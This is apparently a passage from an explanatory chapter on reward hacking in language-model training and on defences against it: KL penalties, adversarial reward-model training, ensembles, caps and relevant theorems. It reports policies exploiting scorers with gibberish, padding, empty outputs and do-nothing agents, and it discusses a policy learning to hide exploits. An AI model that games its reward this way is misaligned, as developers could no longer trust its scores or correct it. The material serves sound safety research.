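Larger penalties can stop a policy from exploiting its scorer, but often by stopping it from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a run in which a model learned to exploit its grading program in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong enough penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.04 delayed a collapse in training on math problems but substantially lowered accuracy.

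With a scorer that only passes or fails outputs, a penalty also preserves the reference model's ratio of correct to wrongly accepted outputs, because the formula multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and writes something that the scorer wrongly accepts in 0.1%. At any beta, one in eleven of the best policy's passing outputs will be wrong. If the reference model solves the problem only once in 100,000 attempts and the scorer still wrongly accepts 0.1%, 99% of the policy's passing outputs will be wrong.

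Training without a penalty can end up with a better mixture than this or a worse one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example of each. In one experiment without a penalty, outputs that exploited the scorer displaced all others, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero. In another setting, training had made such outputs rarer, but raising beta to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

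The penalty has not worked well against language model judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested betas of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a policy that was exploiting a 14-billion-parameter judge. Measured by a stronger judge, exploitation was similar at every value and without a penalty. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues had also found no measurable benefit from a penalty when they measured quality with a more trusted scorer. One likely reason is that many of the outputs that get undeserved high scores from such judges are fluent, so the penalty on them is small.

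A developer whose program checks answers against a reliable key has less need for a penalty, except to maintain variety. With a learned scorer, a penalty strong enough to rule out gibberish is worth keeping. If the developer raises it further to suppress fluent exploits or trivial outputs, the lost learning will usually outweigh the benefit.

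## Making the scorer harder to fool

A KL penalty makes the scorer's mistakes less rewarding to exploit but doesn't remove them. A developer can also try to correct the mistakes, or withhold reward where the scorer is likely to make them.

### Training on outputs that fool the scorer

The most direct repair is to attack a reward model, collect the outputs that fool it and retrain it to score them low. The hard part is recognizing those outputs without paying people to read them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attack policy by reinforcement learning. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the second one, and T the average R₁ score of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The attack policy's reward is

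R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough that the second case always gives a lower reward. The attack policy therefore has to outscore ordinary answers on the first reward model, and it then gets more reward when the second model scores its text badly. The researchers tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With equal weights, the attack tended to find answers that both models scored highly and one scored even higher, and its success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

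An output enters the new training data if R₁ exceeds T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers, a level that about 2.5% of draws from a bell curve would exceed. The researchers pair each such output with an ordinary answer that scored above average and label the ordinary answer as better, so no person has to judge the pair. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

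Before any retraining, the attack worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that it had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they read, respectively. The first model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

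In training runs on real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with an Adv-RM reward model as with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting, where a large reward model stood in for human preferences, the best policy was only slightly better with Adv-RM, so the main benefit is that training can run longer before it goes wrong. Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours, against 224 for conventional training. Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another. A method that needs less compute, using answers to other prompts as the bad examples, was competitive but made training less stable.

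Adv-RM misses any mistake that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. It selects training examples using the first model's score minus λ times the second's. Suppose λ is 10 and ordinary answers have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on both models, with a correlation of 0.8. For a nonsense string that scores 1.5 on the first model and −2 on the second, this weighted difference is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the string enters the training data. A nonsense string that scores 3 on both models is more dangerous, but its weighted difference is about 2.9 standard deviations below the average, so it stays out.

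A scorer that resists one attack may also still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models against several kinds of attack and then tried each attack on every model. In the first three columns below, the attacker edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. In the last column, the attacker added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

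| Trained against | Typos and word shuffling | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word shuffling | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
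| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combination also included a method that perturbs the model's internal representation of each token, but left out paraphrases because they had helped so little. Swapping in plausible words still fooled the scorer nearly every time.

The success rates understate the improvement, because the attacker could test up to about 131,000 edited versions of each answer. Fooling the combined model took an average of 276 steps with typos and shuffling, up from 98, and 83 with plausible word swaps, up from 49. A policy in ordinary training doesn't try nearly this many edits to any one answer, so a scorer that takes longer to fool may be good enough for a given run.

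The trained policies benefited slightly. With a beta of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the policy trained on the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the unprotected model in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. Policies trained on the combined model also tended to stay closer to the reference model.

### Using several scorers

If different scorers make different mistakes, a developer can base the reward on several of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the mistakes differ. They pretrained a language model (the first, general stage of training, on a large body of text) five times, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and model size.

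On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 new outputs, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, including on outputs that the others rated much lower. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreements.

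The researchers then combined scorers in groups of five. Groups did better than single scorers, and groups whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than groups whose members shared one. To combine the scores within a group, the researchers compared the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. The next table applies these rules to invented scores from five scorers.

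| Output | Scores | First scorer alone | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gibberish that fools one scorer | 12, −2, −3, −1, −2 | 12 | 0.8 | −2 | −4.8 | −3 |
| Gibberish that fools all five | 12, 9, 10, 8, 11 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Wedding ending | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 4 |

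Every rule ranks the first kind of gibberish below the ordinary output, but the mean does so only narrowly, and a score of 14 from the first scorer would have reversed its ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior to the other rules, although it looks safest in this example. One likely reason is that whenever a single scorer underrates good work, the minimum does too.

A developer who uses the minimum or the median must also put the scores on a common scale. Preference data determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add 5 points to every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well. That model's score would then not be the minimum for that prompt, however bad the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

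The larger problem is the third row of the table. If each scorer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of K scorers has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation of the error to 45% of its original size if their errors are independent, but only to 77% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of scorers will bring it below 71%. These figures are optimistic, because optimization pushes the policy toward outputs on which the scorers err together.

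Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants rewarded for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and that summarizers rewarded for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. All the scorers had been trained on the same preference data, so they had probably learned the same bias toward long answers.

More recent work hasn't removed this limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues for ensembles. It proves that the gains from training carry over to the true reward when the scorer is close to that reward on average over the reference model's outputs, and it gives a rate at which the average of an ensemble converges. But averaging reduces error only as far as the scorers' errors cancel, and the errors they share remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the shared error takes information from outside the ensemble.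 That seems right, since five scorers can agree as closely when they are all wrong as when they are all correct.

Choosing scorers from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on math problems with four language models as judges. One was the policy itself, and the others came from Meta, Hugging Face, and Mistral with NVIDIA. The reward was the average log-probability the judges gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. This reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

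Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring, and pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one several times. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one network with several output layers, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others. These designs save compute by sharing most of the network, so they probably share more of its mistakes too.

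### Withholding reward from unfamiliar outputs

A developer can also penalize outputs that are unfamiliar to the scorer, accepting that it will misjudge them. This penalty depends on how far an output lies from what the scorer has learned to judge, whereas a KL penalty depends on the reference model. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the preference data often come from another model, so text that is ordinary for the reference model may still be new to the scorer.

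Subtracting the standard deviation of several scores mildly penalizes unfamiliar text, since scorers tend to disagree about it. Miao and colleagues constrain training with the reward model's internal representations, which they also use for detection, and say this leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty does. Worst-case scoring can make the penalty for unfamiliarity severe. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to do well under the worst reward function that remains plausible. Data place no limit on how bad an unseen action might be, so the paper gives every unseen action a fixed minimum reward when it evaluates the worst case.

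Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, objects that such a penalty punishes good novelty along with bad. The original reward was meant to express what the developer wanted, and the penalty adds a term that expresses something else. He worries that an agent acting in the world might try to keep the world from changing, because large improvements would also be unfamiliar. He makes a similar complaint about optimizing for the worst case. Jenner does think the detector has an easier job than the scorer, because it only has to recognize that an output is strange, without judging its quality. But it must do this reliably enough that the policy can't fool it too.

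For a language model, the harm he describes would be more modest. A story in an original style or a proof by an unusual method might lose reward. Bukharin and colleagues provide some evidence that penalizing disagreement between scorers would affect good answers as well as bad ones. Their measure of disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among outputs from the attack policy, but only −0.05 among a starting policy's ordinary answers. A penalty that applies only above a high threshold should therefore do less damage than one that subtracts a little for every disagreement, though it would still miss strange text that the scorers agree about.

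### Relabeling the policy's outputs, and whether patching can keep up

A developer can find outputs that fool a reward model by training a policy against it, without having to predict them. People judge samples of the policy's latest outputs, the developer retrains the reward model on those judgments, and the policy's training continues. Because the labels cover what the policy currently produces, the labelers soon see any exploit that has become common.

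Labels can miss a rare exploit for a while. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit, a batch of 500 labels has only about a 5% chance of containing it. If each round of training multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.5, it will make up half of the outputs after about 23 rounds. A developer who collects labels every 5 rounds will notice it before it becomes that common, but with 50 rounds between batches, it may already make up most of the outputs when the developer finds it.

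Researchers disagree about whether repeated corrections of this kind are enough. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of FAR AI argues that they may not be. His best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current machine learning system that does anything difficult. Image classifiers remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of research on defenses, and KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost 97% of its games against an adversary trained with less than 14% as much computation. A policy trained on a reward model's score is rewarded for finding such weaknesses in that model. Gleave notes that reward models have continued to overrate gibberish even when developers updated them on new outputs, so the developers still needed a KL penalty.

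Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the essay's comments that in ordinary training from human feedback, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy is likely to write, so it doesn't need to be robust. Each round of labels allows a little more optimization, and the next round corrects whatever mistakes in the reward model the policy has found. With a fragile reward model, developers would need more labels for the same progress. Greenblatt saw no sign that this was becoming a serious problem, since larger models seemed to need fewer labels and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix early, visible failures.

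Gleave accepted much of this for training in which people keep judging the policy's outputs. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another and become useless, which is probably not dangerous. But he argued that the number of labels needed could matter enormously. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, or exponentially if people must correct most exploits one by one. He also expected that teaching a model new abilities would take far more training than bringing out existing ones, and that people couldn't label quickly enough to keep up. More labels wouldn't help on tasks too complex for people to judge.

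They also disagreed about what happens to a policy that has earned reward from an exploit for a while. Greenblatt thought the effects would be mostly harmless once the labels caught up. Gleave feared that training might instead teach the policy to hide the behavior better. The essay suggests returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint each time the reward model improves, so that the same exploit can't work repeatedly. A developer could also compare the policies trained before and after the update, since a large difference might reveal an exploit.

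The experiments above partly support both Greenblatt and Gleave. Two rounds of about 1,000 pairs stopped the attack by Bukharin and colleagues, which is the kind of quick repair Greenblatt expects. But Tamber and colleagues found that training against one attack often left others working, as Gleave would expect. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues also succeeded on a leading reward model in 2026. None of these experiments measured how many fresh labels a developer needs for each further step of optimization, which is what Greenblatt and Gleave disagree about.

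Greenblatt's argument seems sound when labels arrive often and labelers can recognize a bad output. It doesn't apply when the scorer stays fixed for the whole run, as many computed rewards do. It also depends on what the labelers prefer. The copied summaries described earlier persisted through 19 updates of the reward model because the labelers preferred them.

### A trivial output with the right score

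Suppose the scorer measures cheerfulness and the policy ends every story with a wedding. In the last row of the ensemble table, the wedding beats the ordinary ending by almost exactly 4 points under every rule, because the scorers all rate it similarly and accurately. Taking the minimum barely lowers the wedding's score, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers it no more than it lowers the ordinary ending's score.

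Adv-RM wouldn't collect the weddings as bad examples either. In the earlier illustration, a wedding that scores 2 on both reward models falls about 2 standard deviations below the average, while the threshold is 1.96 above it. If a developer added weddings to the bad examples by hand, the scorer would wrongly learn that weddings aren't cheerful. An unfamiliarity penalty wouldn't lower their scores, since weddings are common in fiction. New labels would support the high scores as long as labelers were asked whether the text is cheerful.

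Eisenstein and colleagues may have recorded a real case of this. When they rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source, the policy wrote summaries that were too short. They list this among the errors that all the scorers shared. But a summary that makes only one safe claim probably is consistent with its source. If so, the scorers agreed because they were correct. A more accurate scorer added to the ensemble would also give the short summaries a high score.

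## Changing what the reward measures

When a policy earns its reward with trivial outputs, the developer has to change the reward so that good work scores higher. The developer can make some of these changes before training, when finding a mistake takes minutes instead of a whole run.

### Scoring trivial outputs first

The developer writes a script that produces low-effort outputs, then scores them alongside some decent work. These should include an empty output, the same sentence for every prompt, a copy of the source text and, if the job has several tasks, an output that completes only one. If any of these scores as well as the decent work, the reward isn't ready for training.

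For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues used a script of this kind, which copies a source's first three sentences. If they had tested it before training, they would have learned from its success that their labelers favored copying.

An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, checks whether an agent left the company's database in the correct state and sometimes whether its replies contain certain text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is nonrefundable. Refusing and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged, so either one passes the database check. *The Double Measurement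 Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same flaw without running a model, by passing an empty record to the scorer, which accepted it for 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

Sometimes the fault is in the scoring code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarize and then stopped. The scoring program gave the empty summary a perfect score, although its own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

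Testing a reward only on lazy outputs isn't enough, because a reward that gives everything zero would pass. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, tested its scoring on scripted policies before evaluating any AI model. A policy that knew the right answer had to outscore one that followed a sensible rule of thumb, which had to outscore a naive policy. Policies with a fixed bias, such as always rejecting the proposed scientific model, had to fail on cases where that bias gives the wrong answer.

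Small edits to ordinary answers can reveal subtler problems with a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a medical reward based on a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a language model judges one at a time, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping that recommendation and naming one more checklist item.

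Tasks need the same scrutiny as reward formulas. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a computer terminal, reports rejecting tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements or checks too weak to confirm that the goal was met. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications and found several common design problems.

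### A completion ratio

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to finish what it starts, and sets the reward to the number of tasks finished divided by the number started. Given ten tasks, an assistant that starts all ten and finishes seven scores 0.7, while one that starts and finishes a single task scores 1.0. This is degenerate satisfaction because the score is computed correctly.

Dividing by the ten assigned tasks instead gives 0.7 and 0.1. The assistant can no longer raise its score by starting fewer tasks, because it doesn't control the denominator. But if the program counts a task as finished whenever the assistant marks it finished, the assistant can mark all ten finished and do most of them badly. The last column of the table counts only tasks that pass an inspection.

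| What the assistant does | Finished ÷ started | Finished ÷ assigned | Passed inspection ÷ assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts ten tasks and finishes seven well | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Starts one task and finishes it well | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Marks all ten finished but does only two well | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Starts nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The false marks are a different failure from the single finished task. If the criterion is the number of tasks properly finished, a program that relies on the marks miscounts eight tasks, so this is adversarial exploitation. The new criterion is closer to what the developer wants, but it is harder to measure. Inspection solves that problem only if the assistant can't fool the inspector. Even with an accurate inspector, the ratio counts easy and hard tasks equally, so the assistant may do the seven easiest and leave the three that matter most.

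*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a training reward that counts completed tasks and ignores points for partial progress. *T1* recommends dividing rewards by a fixed number, because dividing by the largest reward in the batch lets one extreme output change the scale for all the others.

### Adding the missing quality

To discourage a model from ending a story in a wedding that doesn't fit the plot, the developer can score how well each continuation follows from the story and combine this with the cheerfulness score. Changing a denominator would not fix this problem. The figures below are invented, and both scores run from 0 to 10.

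| Continuation | Cheerfulness | Continuity | Sum | Sum with cheerfulness doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Good, fairly cheerful story | 7 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 49 |
| Wedding that fools the continuity scorer | 10 | 9 | 19 | 29 | 90 |

If the reward adds the scores for cheerfulness and continuity, extra cheerfulness can make up for poor continuity, depending on the weights. Multiplying the scores makes this much harder, because a low score on either keeps the reward low. A constraint is stricter still, since it gives no reward unless continuity reaches a set level.

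*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, with the sum of the rubric's criteria as the reward. The model's score on a benchmark's case-by-case rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for making the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote the criteria for the second score, and those criteria were not used in training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

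The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. Suppose a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water are worth one point each, and the policy gets the decision right 20% of the time. If the policy starts adding the reminder to every answer, its average reward rises by one point when the criteria are scored separately, but by only 0.4 when an answer must meet both to earn the two points.

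Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding conditions that cancel the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. The policy could still add up credit across groups, and its answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. A language model did the scoring, though the researchers had calibrated it against physicians.

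Something besides the summing must have contributed, and missing criteria are a likely cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical run with a strong judge that made fewer mistakes about individual criteria. Three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared without it. The run is good evidence that a more accurate scorer does not fix an incomplete rubric.

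If nobody can write down the missing quality, a developer may be able to learn it from examples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human work from the policy's. Their reward is

R = v · D

where v is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. An output that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks.

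They tried the combined reward on program repair. A policy trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those people make. On a number puzzle whose checker had a deliberate flaw, the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while a policy trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. Here, rewarding a quality that the checker didn't measure also protected against the checker's mistakes, probably because the exploits didn't look like human solutions.

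A learned quality term can itself be exploited, as in the last row of the table. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias plus random noise, and treats hacking as training that increases the bias. A program that counts words has no such bias, but adding a judge of quality to stop useless text introduces one into the combined reward. The judge then needs the same defenses as any other learned scorer, such as ensembles or training on adversarial examples. Damani and colleagues retrain the discriminator alongside the policy. They also let it see only chosen features, because it might otherwise learn to recognize incidental differences, such as formatting.

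Simple penalties are hard to trick but easy to avoid with a trivial output. *RUBAS* (2026), on training agents to act safely, describes deducting 0.6 if the policy leaves its reasoning empty. A single word of reasoning would presumably avoid the deduction. A bonus for a useful intermediate step can do more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which, with even a small reward for reaching such a step, the optimal policy stays there and never goes on to the real goal.

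### Capping the score and stopping early

A developer can also stop rewarding improvement once the score is good enough. If any cheerfulness above 7 counts as 7, a wedding no longer scores higher on cheerfulness than a good story, and continuity determines which gets the higher reward. In the three-class example with good stories added, no value of beta brought the good stories' share above about 14%. Capping the score at 3, which good stories already reach, raises their share to about 91% with beta at 0.2. The trivial outputs then score the same as good stories and are a tenth as common under the reference model.

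Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested smooth caps on a reward model's scores. Their preferred reward is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r − r₀)</sup>)

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 above earns 0.993. Improving from 5 points above to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the policy gains almost nothing by finding extreme scores.

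Researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. A language model then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
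| Smooth cap | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the ceiling is tied to a running average, which rises with the policy's scores. In a separate comparison with fixed ceilings, a lower ceiling gave better results. Some of the benefit came from steadier training rather than from removing the reward for extreme scores. The algorithm in the table trains a second network to predict rewards, and very large rewards disrupt it. The smooth cap helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

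The developer still has to choose the right level for the cap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions nine policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, which all earned more than 75% of a reference reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, so a useful cap for that formula might be lower than a developer would guess. A cap also doesn't help if trivial outputs reach it more reliably than good ones, as one-word answers do when the reward is for meeting a limit on word use.

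A capped reward also makes it easier to decide when to stop training, because it levels off, whereas an uncapped reward can keep rising while the outputs get worse. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate was still high around the point where the capped reward leveled off.

Without a plateau, the developer must often measure something the reward omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when its medical policies were retrained, their score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who checked every 100 steps would have missed most of the decline. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy would have learned later. If the developer uses a judge to choose the best checkpoint, the choice will favor checkpoints whose outputs fool that judge.

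### Rewarding variety

When many outputs earn the same top score, the reward does not encourage the policy to keep producing all of them. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that giving all the probability to one of them is also optimal. A developer can discourage this by scoring several outputs together and rewarding differences among them.

A policy can exploit a reward for variety by varying its responses in ways that don't matter. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a policy that was rewarded for variety and for correct answers to math problems. It learned to write the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the variety score by a measure of how closely the response resembled the prompt, the policy added random text that was superficially related to the problem. It didn't add random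 text when a reward model rated the whole response instead of only the final answer.

Other designs reward variety only in good outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reward that compares six responses to each prompt and gives credit for variety only to those above a quality threshold. *GARDO* proposes using variety to multiply the training signal for high-quality images, so a low-quality image gets no credit for being unusual.

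These methods would discourage the policy from writing the same wedding in all six responses to a story prompt, but it might write six weddings in different places. Comparing responses to a single prompt also misses repetition across prompts, such as a wedding in one of the six responses to every prompt. The discriminator that Damani and colleagues trained can detect this repetition, because a feature that appears more often in the policy's stories than in human ones helps distinguish the two.

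### Replacing the formula with human preferences

People can judge qualities that no one has managed to put into a formula. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 human choices and another on the Amazon classifier, and labelers preferred the first for 77% of 1,024 book excerpts. For each excerpt, three labelers judged two continuations from each policy, and the majority decided.

With that many contexts, sampling error is only about ±3 percentage points. But the figure compares one training run of each kind, and the researchers thought differences between runs were the largest source of uncertainty. The labelers also came from the same company that supplied the training judgments. This overlap favored the policy that had learned their tastes. Using 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 made little difference.

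A loophole remains because the policy learns to please the labelers, whose choices may not match what the developer wants. When the researchers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A shortcut that labelers share does more damage than random disagreement, as the copied summaries showed. The developer also has to ask for the best continuation overall, since labelers asked for the happiest one may still favor weddings. A reward model is still a learned scorer, so gibberish can fool it.

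### What theory rules out

It would be convenient to have a reward that leaves some things out but is still safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is rarely possible under a strict definition of safety. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

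Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards under the two functions. If J₁ uses the computed reward and J₂ the true one, moving from π to π′ raises the average computed reward but lowers the average true reward.

Their theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. Over that set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. The same-order case is little help to a developer, because it requires a reward that already ranks every policy correctly.

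Suppose bad, fair and excellent stories are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a scorer gives 0 to bad stories and 1 to the rest. The scorer never scores a worse story above a better one. A policy that writes excellent stories half the time and bad ones otherwise has an average score of 0.5 and an average value of 1.5. If training turns it into one that always writes fair stories, the average score rises to 1 but the average value falls to 1.

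The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that includes some policy along with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest score, or to nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion. A KL limit shouldn't either, because small changes to the reference model's probabilities stay within the limit.

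Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two of them behave differently, then for any true reward there is another reward that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. In the story example, the scorer is safe if the only policies are to always write bad stories, always write fair ones or always write excellent ones. A developer choosing among ten saved checkpoints is also choosing from a finite list, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer's reward is one of the safe ones.

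Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it favors cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a reward can safely omit rooms if together they matter no more than any single room it includes.

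They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reward as hackable even when the only problem is a low score for some complicated, valuable behavior that training would probably never find. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but many hackable rewards may still work well in practice.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when a reward omits some of what a person wants. It describes the world by a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The reward always rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. If optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources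 to increase an attribute that earns reward.

One of their examples is a recommendation system whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. A system rewarded only for ad revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to 0, so the total drops to about 14.1.

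The damage in this example is limited because nothing can fall below 0. If an ignored attribute can fall low enough, a second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete reward eventually makes the outcome worse than any chosen level. For every level of value, the achievable states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, since giving up more and more of one thing for another eventually stops being worthwhile.

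The first theorem fits the wedding stories fairly well, since words that describe a celebration can't also continue the plot. The second fits them less well, because there is a limit to how bad a 24-token continuation can be. A capped reward avoids the assumption that more of a rewarded attribute always increases the reward. Once the policy reaches the cap, it gets no more reward for sacrificing more of the plot, although the reward still doesn't protect the plot.

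Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the system has to leave every ignored attribute unchanged, and the reward values the others as the person does, any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard to arrange without a full list of what matters. The person can instead update the reward at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where improvement is currently worth the most for the resources used. Outcomes then keep improving until the attributes left out matter as much as those included, as long as the system changes slowly enough between updates and wastes nothing. The person still has to monitor what the reward ignores, which for the story writer means asking readers about the plot throughout training and adding it to the reward when their ratings begin to fall.
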